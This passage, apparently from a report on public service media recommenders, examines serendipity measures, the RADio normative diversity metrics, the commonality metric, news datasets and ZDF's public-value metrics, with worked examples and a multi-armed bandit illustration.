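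For privacy reasons, the data contained no ratings or personal details, so the researchers assumed that a viewer who finished a programme was more likely to have liked it. They estimated each person's main language from the subtitles, since somebody who watches a German series with French subtitles probably speaks French. They then built a profile for each viewer, giving more weight to the features of liked programmes than of disliked ones, and sorted the profiles into clusters. One of their three clustering methods was k-means, which assigns every profile to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

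The system finds the cluster nearest to the viewer's own and recommends programmes its members liked. The idea is that a neighbouring cluster has slightly different habits, so its favourites will be new to the viewer but not too strange. The engine combined this method with collaborative and content-based filtering.

Manzo and colleagues adopted the definition of serendipity as relevant, novel and unexpected, and treated cultural diversity as one of its main sources. They listed serendipity among their evaluation metrics but reported no score for it, only how closely the system predicted the inferred ratings. The root mean square error when recommending from one cluster to another was 0.40, which they considered highly effective. Other errors are hard to interpret. Under the scoring system that did best overall, in which a like counts as 1, the average error for users with 500 views was 10.3,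 so those predictions were evidently not on the same scale as the ratings.

The coverage figures give little support to the claim of wider discovery. The cluster method recommended 10.2% of the catalogue, about half as much as collaborative filtering (19.7%) or random choice (20.1%) and slightly more than content-based filtering (8.9%).

The researchers concluded that users in the same cluster are more likely to discover new content "with a low risk of disliking it". That is a much weaker claim than serendipity. A third crime drama carries a very low risk of dislike for Maya, and so does a programme that leaves her indifferent. Low risk is only a rough measure of whether a programme is welcome, because the researchers never asked users whether they liked anything. They also did not measure whether the programmes were unexpected, and choosing the nearest cluster reduces surprise along with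 risk.

PlaySuisse could have run a more direct test. The researchers had an estimate of each viewer's main language, so they could have compared how many French speakers finished a German-language programme among those who were recommended it and those who were not.

### How people describe it

To learn how users experience serendipity, Binst and colleagues interviewed 17 people in Belgium, aged 20 to 60, between July and December 2024. They asked about valuable discoveries people had made through recommenders, and about bad recommendations. They analysed each batch of interviews before the next one and stopped when the last three changed nothing in their framework. They concluded that serendipity is an unintended encounter with content that feels "fortuitous, refreshing, and enriching". All three qualities must be present, but each can arise in several ways. Content can be refreshing, for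 example, because it is new, because it is unlike the person's usual choices, or because it revives an old interest.

Some of this agrees with the formulas. One man liked the recommendations for both *Avatar* and the series *One Piece*, but only *One Piece* felt serendipitous, because he would have heard the hype about *Avatar* anyway. A popularity baseline would make the same distinction.

A formula would have missed other experiences. Another participant discovered a new wave band from Belarus through Spotify, and later went to new wave parties and a yearly festival in The Hague. The music matched his existing taste, so a genre baseline would have classed it as expected. Binst and colleagues call this taste-deepening serendipity. A third person rediscovered Taylor Swift through a TikTok trend, which any measure that requires the item to be new would miss. The researchers think the long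 argument over whether a serendipitous item should be like or unlike the user's history comes from confusing taste-deepening with taste-broadening, in which the person comes to like something unusual.

The interviews are also evidence against formulas that add up the components of serendipity. *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Kang, Zhao and Chen, 2025) examines one that gives relevance a weight of 70% and unexpectedness 30%. With this formula, a perfectly relevant but wholly predictable programme would score 0.70, more than the 0.60 for a programme rated 0.6 on both. Binst and colleagues instead suggest a minimum for each component.

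In the case closest to what a public broadcaster hopes for, Netflix put a documentary about twins at the top of the screen for a woman who mostly watched fantasy series. What she saw about the twin on a vegan diet led her to become a vegetarian. But the study does not show how common such encounters are, because the interviewers asked for memorable discoveries. Many participants struggled to think of a recommendation that had improved their lives. The interviews were mostly about large international platforms such as Spotify, Instagram and Netflix, and nobody discussed a public broadcaster's service.

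Larger surveys show that the formulas predict people's answers poorly. Kang and colleagues compared four of them with ratings from 11,383 shoppers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, and 481 users of the film site MovieLens. The best formula had a correlation of 0.046 with the shoppers' ratings and 0.057 with the film ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The researchers also told language models to answer as the user would. These predicted the ratings better than the formulas, and a combination of three reached a correlation of 0.215, which is still weak, though newer models may do better. Telling a model how curious each shopper was raised the correlation from roughly 0.1 to 0.18, so people apparently differ in whether they find the same recommendation a pleasant surprise or a nuisance.

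The survey questions may be part of the problem. The shoppers answered a single question about "pleasant surprise", and the film score averaged three answers about unexpectedness, so neither survey distinguished the kinds of serendipity people described in the interviews.

### Asking viewers and waiting for them

Binst and Smets (2026), in *The Serendiptionnaire*, wrote a better questionnaire. They tested it in 27 interviews, in which people used a familiar platform and then thought aloud while filling in the form. The researchers reworded questions until respondents understood them as intended. For taste-broadening, the rule is:

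taste-broadening = (at least one fortuitous condition) and (unusual) and (intriguing)

A condition holds if the user at least "somewhat agrees" with one of its statements, such as "I encountered something different from my typical preferences". All the conditions must hold for the same recommendation or session, so a surprising but dull recommendation and a separate, interesting crime drama do not together count as a serendipitous encounter.

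The work also led them to relax their definition. People who open an app to explore can hardly call a discovery unintended, so the definition no longer requires that. A negative reaction no longer rules out serendipity either, because bad news may disturb people and still be useful to them. This second change matters to a broadcaster with a duty to inform, since a viewer might switch off a film about sewage in rivers and still be glad to know about it.

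Answering questions about every recommendation takes up viewers' time and soon becomes repetitive. Binst and Smets suggest asking the most decisive question first and dropping the recommendations that fail it. A team also needs to adapt the wording to its own service and pilot it. Binst and Smets's interviews established that people understood the questions, but not that the answers predict any lasting change. One respondent pointed out that you may only find out later whether something inspired you.

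A broadcaster could therefore check later whether viewers return to the new genre by themselves. There is some reason to expect a connection, since *RecField* (2026) cites a survey of MovieLens users in which serendipitous films were associated with broader preferences. However, the survey relied on users' own reports, which nobody compared with their later viewing.

Such a test would need random assignment, because some people take up documentaries without a recommendation. If 2.0% of crime viewers choose a documentary unprompted within three months, and one good recommendation raises this to 2.3%, the test would need about 37,000 viewers per group. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb for group size, 16 × p × (1 − p) / d², where p is the average rate and d is the difference (here, 16 × 0.0215 × 0.9785 / 0.003²). The team would have to keep each person's viewing history for months and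 avoid recommending more documentaries in the meantime, because those recommendations could also raise viewing. Later viewing is still engagement, but it is harder to produce with a catchy picture and closer to what the broadcaster wants. Counting later viewing would miss people who learned all they needed from one film.

### Surprise or randomness

A shop may want surprising recommendations because they sell obscure stock, but for a public broadcaster they are a way to widen people's interests. Manzo and colleagues assume this purpose when they write that public streaming services should expand viewers' cultural landscape. Random recommendations are also surprising, and a few will succeed, so a useful metric must distinguish deliberate attempts to widen interests from luck.

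The formula of Ge and colleagues can do this on average. Suppose that large groups of crime viewers each get one programme from outside the genre baseline, and that a control group gets another crime drama. The figures are invented:

| Programme shown | Liked it (serendipity score) | Chose a documentary within three months |
|---|---|---|
| Another crime drama | Not counted | 2.0% |
| Random programme | 4% | 2.1% |
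| Football highlights | 8% | 2.0% |
| Documentary on water companies | 6% | 2.3% |

The random programme has the lowest serendipity score, so the formula does distinguish chance from good guesses, but only across many viewers, because a single lucky pick looks the same as a well-chosen one. Football scores highest, although it leads nobody to documentaries. In the last column the documentary ranks first, but it differs from the random programme by only 0.2 points. By the same rule of thumb, it would take about 86,000 viewers per group to detect that difference reliably.

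Ge and colleagues warn that users who get useless surprises may stop following recommendations altogether, and they suggest putting the riskier items in a separate list. A broadcaster that does this can add a few random programmes to the same list and compare its deliberate choices with them.

The last column works only because someone first chose documentaries as the interest to widen. If the broadcaster had chosen sport, football might have ranked first. The serendipity formula treats every unexpected programme alike, and Maya's viewing record cannot determine whether she should discover programmes about football, opera or the water supply.

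## Can a metric express a democratic or civic purpose?

Natali Helberger, a professor at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, concluded in her 2019 work on the democratic role of news recommenders that what counts as a diverse recommendation depends on which theory of democracy one holds. She described four: liberal, participatory, deliberative and critical. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020), by Vrijenhoek, Kaya, Helberger and colleagues, turned these four models into targets for five metrics. Researchers call this normative diversity, meaning diversity defined by a stated social or democratic purpose. They contrast it with descriptive measures such as intra-list diversity, which count differences without a criterion for which ones matter.

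### Four models of what news is for

The liberal model assumes that citizens know best what they need. In this model, citizens react to what politicians do, so a good citizen doesn't have to follow politics closely. A liberal recommender helps people specialise in what interests them, at a level and in a style that suits them. It has to show them news about prominent issues, especially near an election, but everything else it recommends can be celebrity news if that is what interests them.

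In the participatory model, citizens actively help their community thrive, so they should not ignore politics. Everyone should hear about the same topics, but the articles can differ because some readers need simpler explanations. The main political viewpoints appear roughly in proportion to their weight in society, and the tone may be warm enough to encourage people to take part.

In the deliberative model, people form their opinions by arguing with one another. A deliberative recommender therefore concentrates on the issues at the centre of public debate, gives competing views equal space, and promotes content with an impartial tone. Critical theorists object that such calm debate hides inequality and suits those who already dominate it. A critical recommender promotes marginalised voices and allows anger and provocation.

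Suppose parliament is debating a bill to fine water companies for sewage spills. Maya, who mostly reads short articles about crime, opens her broadcaster's news app.

| Model | Maya's list |
|---|---|
| Liberal | Day three of a gang trial; how detectives found a stolen painting; a short profile of a crime novelist |
| Participatory | The water bill in 300 words; where the main parties stand; a family on the closure of its local beach, with details of a public consultation |
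| Deliberative | A minister's case for the fines; the companies' case against them; an engineer and an economist discuss alternatives |
| Critical | An angry column from an estate beside the polluted river; a Traveller family on life without mains water; sewage workers on their pay |

Vrijenhoek and colleagues argued in 2020 that no model is better than the others and that each media organisation should choose one to fit its mission. This is hard for a public broadcaster whose duties fit different models. The BBC's duty to provide impartial news fits the deliberative model, its duty to help people take part in democracy fits the participatory model, and its duty to represent and serve communities in every nation and region sometimes supports the critical model. Its duty to entertain fits the liberal model most easily. The Charter does not rank these duties, so someone at the BBC would have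 to rank them or use different models in different parts of the app.

### Five metrics and their targets

Each of the five metrics compares a recommendation list with something else:

- Calibration compares it with what the user has read before. Engineers calculate it once for topics and once for complexity, since Maya may want articles as simple as her usual ones but on other subjects.
- Fragmentation compares it with other users' lists. It counts news stories, so two people who read different articles about the water bill still share a story.
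- Activation compares the strength of emotion in the recommended articles with that in all the available articles. The reasoning is that emotion, and anger in particular, moves people to act.
- Representation compares the mix of viewpoints in the list with a chosen mix.
- Alternative voices concerns who is speaking, and compares how often people from minority or marginalised groups appear in the list and in the supply.

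Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022) set the following targets in *RADio*. "Low" means the list should differ little from what it is compared with.

| Metric | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topics) | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration (complexity) | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
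| Representation | – | Reflective | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative voices | – | Medium | – | High |

"Reflective" means that each viewpoint gets its usual share, "equal" means that all viewpoints get the same share, and "inverse" means that the least common viewpoint gets the largest share.

No list can meet the requirements of all four models. Three crime stories keep Maya's topic calibration low, as the liberal model requires, but the participatory model requires it to be high. Showing everybody the water bill lowers fragmentation, as the participatory and deliberative models require, but the liberal model requires high fragmentation. The deliberative and critical models require opposite levels of emotion. The table has no metric with a requirement for both the liberal and critical models, so a recommender could in principle satisfy both by giving Maya crime stories in which marginalised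 people speak angrily about the police. These two models conflict only in the text of the 2020 paper, where a critical recommender is also expected to have low fragmentation, although the paper's table leaves that cell empty.

The targets in these tables are judgements, and they have changed. In her thesis, Vrijenhoek gives the deliberative model a medium target for alternative voices in one chapter and no target in the next. The calibration scale has also been reversed. A close match with the user's taste was "high" calibration in the 2020 table but "low" in the 2022 table. An engineer who combined the calibration target from one paper with the formula from the other would build the opposite of what the editors wanted.

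### One formula for all five

The first versions of the metrics had different scales. Activation ran from −1 to 1 and calibration from 0 to infinity, and only fragmentation took account of the order of the list. RADio, whose name abbreviates "rank-aware divergence metrics to measure normative diversity", replaces them with one formula:

score = √( ½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x) / M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x) / M(x)) )

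Here x runs over the categories of interest, such as political parties. Q(x) is the share of category x in the recommendation, P(x) is its share in the reference distribution, and M(x) is the average of the two. The quantity under the root is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The score is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no category in common.

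To make the top of the list count for more, RADio gives an item in place r a weight of 1/r:

Q(x) = (sum of the weights of items in category x) / (sum of all the weights)

Suppose 60% of this week's articles presenting a party's view of the water bill present the view of party A, which governs, 30% present party B's and 10% present party C's. Maya gets five of them, in the order A, B, A, C, A. The weights by position are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, which add up to 2.283. Party A's share is (1 + 1/3 + 1/5) / 2.283 = 67%, B's is 22% and C's is 11%. The list scores 0.08 against the supply, a close match.

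The deliberative model's reference distribution gives each party a third, while the critical model's is the inverse of the supply. Vrijenhoek and colleagues give no formula for inverting the supply, but dividing 1 by each party's share and rescaling the results to total 100% gives 11% for A, 22% for B and 67% for C.

| Order of the five articles | Reflective (60/30/10) | Equal (33/33/33) | Inverse (11/22/67) |
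|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, C, A | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| C, B, A, A, A | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Either order, without rank weighting | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.48 |

The two lists contain the same five articles, but the one with party A on top suits the participatory model and the one with party C on top suits the deliberative model.

The table can also be used to prove that the models conflict. The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves like distance on a map, where a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The reflective and inverse references are 0.55 apart, so any list's scores against the two must add up to at least 0.55, and at least one score must be 0.28 or more. The three references would coincide only if the three parties had equal shares of the supply.

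### What the designer has to choose

A team using the formula must choose an aspect, a reference distribution, a desired value and a rank weighting, and each choice can change the result.

In Maya's case, the aspect is the party. The formula treats any two parties as equally different, so replacing one left-wing party with another counts as much as replacing it with a far-right party. Counting parties is also only a stand-in for counting opinions. Software finds names far more easily than arguments, and an article that attacks party C may count as exposure for party C.

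Most of the political judgment lies in choosing the reference. If the broadcaster's newsroom neglects party C and the reference is its own supply, a list that mirrors that supply repeats the neglect and scores well. Vrijenhoek suggests using an outside reference, for instance what other outlets publish or official statistics on political parties. The argument would then be about whether to use seats in parliament, votes or something else, which broadcasters' editors have to argue about anyway.

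A high divergence score is a risky target because divergence measures how far a list is from its reference, but not in which direction. In 2020 Vrijenhoek and colleagues changed the reference for each model and always aimed for a low score. *RADio* instead describes the critical model as requiring high divergence in representation. Measured against the supply, the list with party C on top scores 0.34, while a list of five articles that all present the governing party's view scores 0.49. An engineer told to maximise divergence would therefore choose the second list, and a recommender meant to challenge the powerful would carry only their opinions. Inverting the reference and aiming for a low score avoids this.

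Rank weighting matters most when a recommender only reorders a fixed set of articles. Without weights or a cut-off, the list contains the same articles as the supply, so the score is zero whatever the order. With weights of 1/r, where r is an article's rank, articles below tenth place hardly count.

The formula also doesn't specify the period over which to measure. The 2020 paper notes that individual recommendations need not cover every opinion as long as they do so together, much as the BBC's duty of impartiality applies to its output over time. Vrijenhoek tested this for topic calibration by adding each user's earlier lists to the current one. The divergence fell by about 0.06 on average for the trained recommenders and by 0.03 for random lists. Some of that fall is not evidence of good balance, since a longer list is more likely to include the small categories by chance.

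### Results on the Microsoft News dataset

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested RADio on MIND, a public dataset of what a million users of Microsoft's news site saw and clicked in October and November 2019. They compared four neural recommenders, trained to predict clicks, with a list of the most popular articles and a random list. The scores below cover the first ten articles in each list. The accuracy measure, NDCG, gives more credit for placing the clicked article near the top.

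| Metric | Four neural recommenders | Most popular | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topics) | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Calibration (complexity) | 0.35–0.36 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Fragmentation | 0.88–0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Activation | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Representation | 0.12–0.14 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Alternative voices | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Accuracy (NDCG) | 0.41–0.42 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

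The two recommenders trained on clicks match users' usual topics better than the other two do, as that training should ensure. Otherwise, the four differ little on the metrics.

In 2022 the team suggested that a public broadcaster with participatory aims might prefer the neural recommenders for their low fragmentation and low activation. The team's results provide little support for this. A fragmentation score of 0.88 is low only compared with 0.94, on a scale that ends at 1. For the participatory model, the team's own table sets targets of medium activation and high topic divergence, but the neural recommenders scored lowest on topic divergence. Vrijenhoek's thesis replaces the example with an organisation that wants to help people find topics they already like.

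By the same reading, the random list suits the critical model best, since it diverges most on representation and alternative voices. The researchers did not accept that conclusion. The scores are also odd, because a random draw should resemble the supply about as closely as any other selection does, yet it was the furthest from it. Vrijenhoek mentions that the team made the random selection later in the processing than the others, which may partly explain this.

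The data behind the formula were also rough. The researchers estimated complexity with a readability test based on word and sentence length, and emotion with a program that rates text as positive or negative. For representation, software looked up names in Wikidata, a public database, to find politicians and parties. Anybody the software recognised as a person but could not link to a Wikipedia page counted as a minority voice. That rule would count the local manager of a water company as a minority voice, but not a famous novelist from an ethnic minority. The researchers called the rule largely oversimplified, and they had no correctly labelled articles to check any of the steps against. The formula is mathematically sound, but its results in this test mostly reflected how these tools behaved.

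### Something that everybody has seen

Four of the five metrics judge one user's list at a time, and the fifth, fragmentation, compares users in pairs. A public broadcaster also has a duty to its audience as a whole. In *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (2023), Andres Ferraro and Fernando Diaz, who design music recommenders, and Gustavo Ferreira and Georgina Born, who study media and culture, tried to write that duty as a formula. They took two principles from the literature on public service media, universality and diversity of content. Together, these are supposed to strengthen cultural citizenship, the idea that belonging to a society includes seeing one's own culture represented in it and knowing something of other people's.

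Editors first choose categories that deserve wider exposure, such as films by women or music from West Africa. They do so on behalf of communities that know the field, because a statistical method might pick items that are merely obscure. The metric then measures how familiar each user u is likely to become with a category g:

familiarity(u, g) = Σₖ (1 − γ) γᵏ⁻¹ × (items from g in the first k places) / (all items in g)

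γ is the chance that a user who has looked at one item goes on to the next, so (1 − γ) γᵏ⁻¹ is the chance of stopping after exactly k items. Commonality is the product over all m users:

commonality(g) = familiarity(1, g) × familiarity(2, g) × … × familiarity(m, g)

Multiplying users' familiarity values expresses the principle of universality because the score is zero if even one user's familiarity is zero. An average would let extra exposure for one person make up for another who gets none.

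The ten-programme catalogue shows what this adds. Suppose that a personalised system produces these lists:

- Maya: new crime series, documentary on water companies, football highlights
- Tom: sitcom, film on water company managers, opera recording
- Ruth: classic detective series, *Celebrity homes*, regional news magazine

These recommendations score very well on the earlier measures, with a mean intra-list diversity of 0.94 and coverage of 90%, but no two people have a programme in common. Suppose also that the editors' category is the two water films, and that γ is 0.5. Maya and Tom each have one of the films in second place, so each has a familiarity of (0.25 + 0.125) × ½ = 0.19. Ruth's familiarity is zero. Average familiarity is 0.13, but commonality is zero.

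If the documentary on water companies replaces *Celebrity homes* in Ruth's list, commonality rises to 0.19 × 0.19 × 0.19, or about 0.007. Intra-list diversity stays the same because both programmes are documentaries, and coverage falls to 80%. An engineer using only the older metrics would see no benefit in the change. The three users would still have different lists, but they could now talk to each other about the water companies.

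Low fragmentation would not guarantee that a service fulfils a civic purpose, because the service could achieve it by showing everybody the same celebrity story. Commonality rises only when people share something the editors chose.

The formula assumes that all users start with the same knowledge and see one list each. It also rewards completeness, so a list of 100 films can never make anyone more than 10% familiar with a category of 1,000, however prominent the films are. Because of this, Ferraro and colleagues rank the competing recommenders within each category and add up the ranks instead of averaging scores across categories.

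### Does commonality measure something new?

The researchers compared commonality with existing metrics using ratings of about 3,900 films by 6,040 people, the listening records of 18,711 users of the music site Last.fm, and book ratings by 7,279 users of LibraryThing. In place of editors, they picked categories themselves, such as women artists, independent producers, and work from non-Western regions. They ranked a set of recommenders by each metric and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

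| Existing metric | Films | Music | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (NDCG) | −0.21 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Fairness (disparate exposure) | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Fairness (squared divergence) | 0.35 | 0.64 | −0.65 |
| Diversity (α-NDCG) | −0.06 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Expected intra-list distance | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Expected distance from the user's profile | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Ferraro and colleagues conclude that commonality captures a property that existing metrics miss. This is true of accuracy metrics, so a team that chooses the most accurate recommender has no reason to expect a shared experience as well. No fairness metric tracks commonality consistently either. But commonality agrees quite well with the two distance metrics, the first of which is a version of intra-list diversity that allows for people stopping partway down the list. A τ of 0.78 means that two metrics put a pair of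 recommenders in the same order about nine times in ten. The researchers explain that the distance metrics respond to how often promoted material appears on average, while commonality responds to how often it appears for everyone at once. A case like Ruth's can make them disagree, but this seldom happened among the recommenders in the study.

They also showed that engineers can raise commonality. For each place in the list, their program takes the next item from the personalised ranking with probability p, and otherwise takes the next item from the editors' categories in turn. Lowering p raised commonality and gradually reduced accuracy. So p controls how much accuracy is traded for a shared experience, as α did for variety within one list.

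Ferraro and colleagues did not ask users whether they had become familiar with anything. They acknowledge that they have no later outcome to validate the metric against, and they rely on the argument behind it.

### Frames and other extensions

Other researchers have tried to capture viewpoints more closely by using media frames, the angles from which articles present an issue. A newspaper can treat the sewage bill as a question of cost, health or justice, and two articles that quote the same party may use different frames. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) applies frames to the metrics derived from Helberger's models. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) applies them earlier, at candidate generation.

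*Democratizing News Recommenders* keeps the RADio formula but changes most of the choices about how to apply it. It compares articles by frame and uses no rank weighting, because the candidates have no order yet. Representation compares the frames among the candidates with those in the whole collection. "Alternative voices" compares them with the frames in the user's own history, which is sensible to measure but no longer concerns who is speaking. For a reader used to articles with a health frame, a set of articles with a cost frame would score high, even if all of them quoted company directors. The formula's flexibility makes it useful, but it also allows a metric to keep its name while its democratic purpose changes.

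Vrijenhoek and colleagues use their metrics only to evaluate finished lists. The metrics do not fit directly into ordinary re-ranking methods, which need a distance between two items, because a divergence is defined only for a whole list. *D-RDW* (2025) builds diversity into the recommender itself, which finds articles by a random walk, a series of chance steps along the links between readers and articles. The researchers compared several recommenders against normative targets they had chosen, using Danish news data. D-RDW was among the systems closest to readers' usual topics and among those with the largest divergence in the representation of political parties. This shows that one system can serve both the liberal and critical columns of the table in practice, insofar as the divergence is in the right direction.

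### The limits of public datasets

Most researchers cannot experiment on a broadcaster's live service, so they depend on public datasets. Vrijenhoek and the legal scholar Max van Drunen examined 171 technical papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommender. The MIND dataset appeared in 98 of them, or 57%. The next most common news datasets were Adressa (31), EB-NeRD (9) and Globo (6).

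| Dataset | Source | Period | Users | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | MSN News, an aggregator, in English | 12 October to 22 November 2019 | 1 million | 160,000 |
| Adressa | Adresseavisen, a Norwegian local newspaper | 1 January to 31 March 2017 | 3 million | 48,000 |
| Globo | G1, a Brazilian national news site | 1 to 16 October 2017 | 314,000 | 46,000 |
| EB-NeRD | Ekstra Bladet, a Danish tabloid | 27 April to 8 June 2023 | 1 million | 125,000 |

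All four datasets come from commercial outlets, and none covers the weeks around a national election, when a recommender should inform everyone even under the liberal model. Adressa and Globo record what people clicked but not what they saw and passed over. MIND contains a lot of sport, lifestyle and entertainment, to which metrics about political viewpoints hardly apply. It also keeps each user's reading history fixed, so researchers cannot observe how recommendations change as somebody reads more.

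Results from such short periods depend on the day. Sport received 12.5% of clicks in the six days of MIND data that Vrijenhoek used for training and 24.6% on the single day used for validation. A recommender can look better or worse calibrated only because there was more sport to click on.

This matters because the datasets influence what newsrooms use. During the 2022 Danish election, Ekstra Bladet ran two recommenders that it had trained on its own data, but it chose algorithms that researchers had developed and evaluated using MIND. Microsoft had published MIND with a competition to predict which articles people would click. A team that wanted to optimise for viewpoints instead would first have to label them. No ready-made software does that reliably, according to van Drunen and Vrijenhoek, while labelling by hand is expensive and non-experts are likely to disagree on the labels.

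Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek doubt that one more dataset would solve the problem, because the relevant parties and marginalised groups differ between countries and change over time. They look instead to European law to give researchers continuing access to data. To check whether a recommender serves a marginalised group as well as it serves others, a broadcaster needs to know who belongs to the group and what they read. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek accept that privacy may outweigh diversity here, so some of this data may be better left uncollected.

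## What happened when ZDF turned its legal remit into metrics?

ZDF, one of Germany's two largest public television broadcasters, can test its metrics on the viewers of its streaming service, the ZDFmediathek, whereas outside researchers have to use borrowed data. It has explained many of its choices in public. Much of that explanation comes from Andreas Grün, whom the German news site netzpolitik.org interviewed when he was technical head of ZDF's digital media department. The interviewer started from the premise, on a page headed *demokratische Algorithmen*, that a broadcaster's remit must show in its algorithms as well as in its programmes.

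### What the law requires

In a September 2023 talk, Grün summarised ZDF's remit. The broadcaster must provide "education, information, advice and entertainment, in particular culture". Its reporting must be objective and impartial, and its output as a whole must be balanced and offer "diversity of opinion".

The remit is part of the Interstate Media Treaty, which the German federal states have since amended through the *Siebter Medienänderungsstaatsvertrag* (seventh amending treaty). Under the version in force since December 2025, the broadcasters' output must serve culture, education, information and advice, and entertainment counts if it fits a public service profile. Broadcasters should respect objectivity and impartiality and present the widest possible range of topics and opinions in a balanced way. Their own portals should also show the whole breadth of the remit on the first level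 of choice. In practice this is the start page, and a recommender fills much of it.

The treaty's only sentence on the purpose of recommender systems states that they should enable an open process of opinion formation and a broad discourse oriented towards the common good. *Empfehlungsalgorithmen und Öffentlich-rechtliche Medien* (Börnchen, Mein and Pause, 2025) quotes the 2023 version, which is the same but without the reference to the common good. An engineer can't derive a formula from either wording. A page with two opposing views of the water bill would seem to satisfy either, but so might a page with one film about rivers that everybody discusses the next day.

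Börnchen and colleagues also quote slightly more definite rules from two neighbouring countries. RTBF, Belgium's French-language broadcaster, has a 2023–2027 contract with its government that requires its algorithm to favour the discovery of varied, high-quality content. The algorithm must give priority to information, culture and education without steering users away from what they find interesting. An engineer could at least start by counting programmes in these three fields. Luxembourg's agreement with the radio station 100,7 forbids algorithms that limit the pluralism people actually receive, which is close to what researchers call exposure diversity.

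The remit and the portal rules in the German treaty give individuals no rights, so Maya could not sue ZDF for a start page full of crime drama. Supervisory boards oversee the remit instead, and the broadcasters have to work out for themselves how software should fulfil it.

### From values to four questions

ZDF began in 2019 with an approach Grün called pragmatic. Recommendations had to be relevant and always available, and the service had to be free and transparent, with no compulsory login. The engineers were to measure success by watch time, reach, diversity and coverage. They also ran offline accuracy tests.

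According to Grün, people then watched a far larger number of different programmes, including more niche ones, and the recommendations became the most clicked row on the web and on smart TVs. Simple algorithms could partly compete with complicated ones. He also reported that "mechanical diversity", meaning randomness or a rule that forces different programmes into the list, improved ZDF's business indicators. One plausible reason is that a viewer who doesn't want the first crime drama in a row probably won't want the next four either, so those four waste space.

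This finding is encouraging, but Grün gave no figures for it, and it leaves a harder question unanswered. If forced variety raises viewing, a broadcaster can have both and never has to decide how much viewing it would give up for variety. He also left open whether offline metrics are a good proxy for business indicators, and wanted A/B tests to settle it. (At ARD, Hauck and colleagues later found that the model with the best offline accuracy lost to a simpler one in a live test.)

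By 2022 ZDF had a fuller theory of what it was doing. Grün and Neufeld (2022), in *Translating the Public Service Media Remit into Metrics and Algorithms*, wrote that there is no easy way to measure values such as diversity, fairness and transparency directly, so a broadcaster has to translate them into public value metrics. It should check these alongside clicks and viewing minutes. In his 2023 talk, Grün put the metrics on a middle level between the values and the accuracy scores that data scientists use, and defined each with a short question:

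| Metric | ZDF's question | What the question leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "How much of the catalog?" | Over what period, and whether anybody watched |
| Novelty | "How often niche content?" | How small an audience makes a programme niche |
| Diversity | "How diverse is the content?" | What makes two programmes different |
| Serendipity | "How often is content outside prior known areas of interest?" | Whether the viewer was glad of it |

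The team must have made these choices in its code, since it could not have calculated the metrics otherwise. The serendipity question differs most from the research because it leaves out the viewer's reaction. If the opera recording appeared on Maya's page every evening and she always ignored it, it would still count as serendipity each time under ZDF's wording.

ZDF addressed transparency with documents instead of a metric. It adopted model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. A model card briefly describes what a trained model is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and where it fails. ZDF also set up a public website, algorithmen.zdf.de, which explains the purpose, algorithm and metrics of each place where it uses a recommender, such as the "Because you…" row. Grün's rule was that ZDF must publicly explain whatever it does, "without any ifs and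 buts". This seems the most faithful part of the translation, because publishing fulfills a duty to be open and a transparency score would add little.

### How a bandit works

The recommender in the first section stopped showing the documentary on water companies after ten displays without a click. Grün's answer was "Escape your own past: exploration is key!", and ZDF explored with a multi-armed bandit, a method named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown odds, and each coin played on a promising machine can't be used to learn about the others.

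In a recommender the programmes are the machines, and the method goes like this:

1. Give each programme a score that combines its record so far with some credit for being untested.
2. Show the programmes with the highest scores.
3. Observe which ones people click on.
4. Update the records and start again.

Showing the programme with the best record is called exploitation, and showing an uncertain one in order to learn about it is called exploration. There are several ways to balance them. Grün didn't name ZDF's, so the version below is only an illustration of a common type:

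score = estimated chance of a click + 0.15 × √(ln N / (displays + 20))

The estimated chance is the same as in the first section, (clicks + 1) / (displays + 20), and N is the total number of displays across all programmes. The second term is the credit for being untested, which is large for a programme with few displays and shrinks as they accumulate. The number 0.15 controls how strongly the system favours less-tested programmes.

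Suppose the app shows the two highest-scoring programmes to 100 crime viewers in each round. The system does not have these viewers' true click rates, which are 12% for the crime series, 8% for the football, 10% for the documentary and 2% for the opera. The programmes the app shows are in bold.

| Programme | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New crime series | **13.1%** | **13.1%** | **13.1%** |
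| Football highlights | 9.4% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Documentary on water companies | 10.8% | **10.9%** | **12.1%** |
| Opera recording | **14.2%** | 6.3% | 6.3% |

The recommender tries the opera first because nobody has seen it. The opera gets two clicks, and its score drops sharply. The documentary then takes the free place, gets ten clicks and keeps it. Football would have had eight clicks, so trying the opera lost about six. The documentary gets two more than football in every round, which makes up the loss after three rounds.

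Suppose instead that only six in a hundred crime viewers would click on the documentary. Its score in round 3 would be 9.0%, and football would return to the page in its place. A bandit gives a neglected programme a trial, but if clicks are the reward, the trial only measures how often people click on it.

### New programmes and the stage

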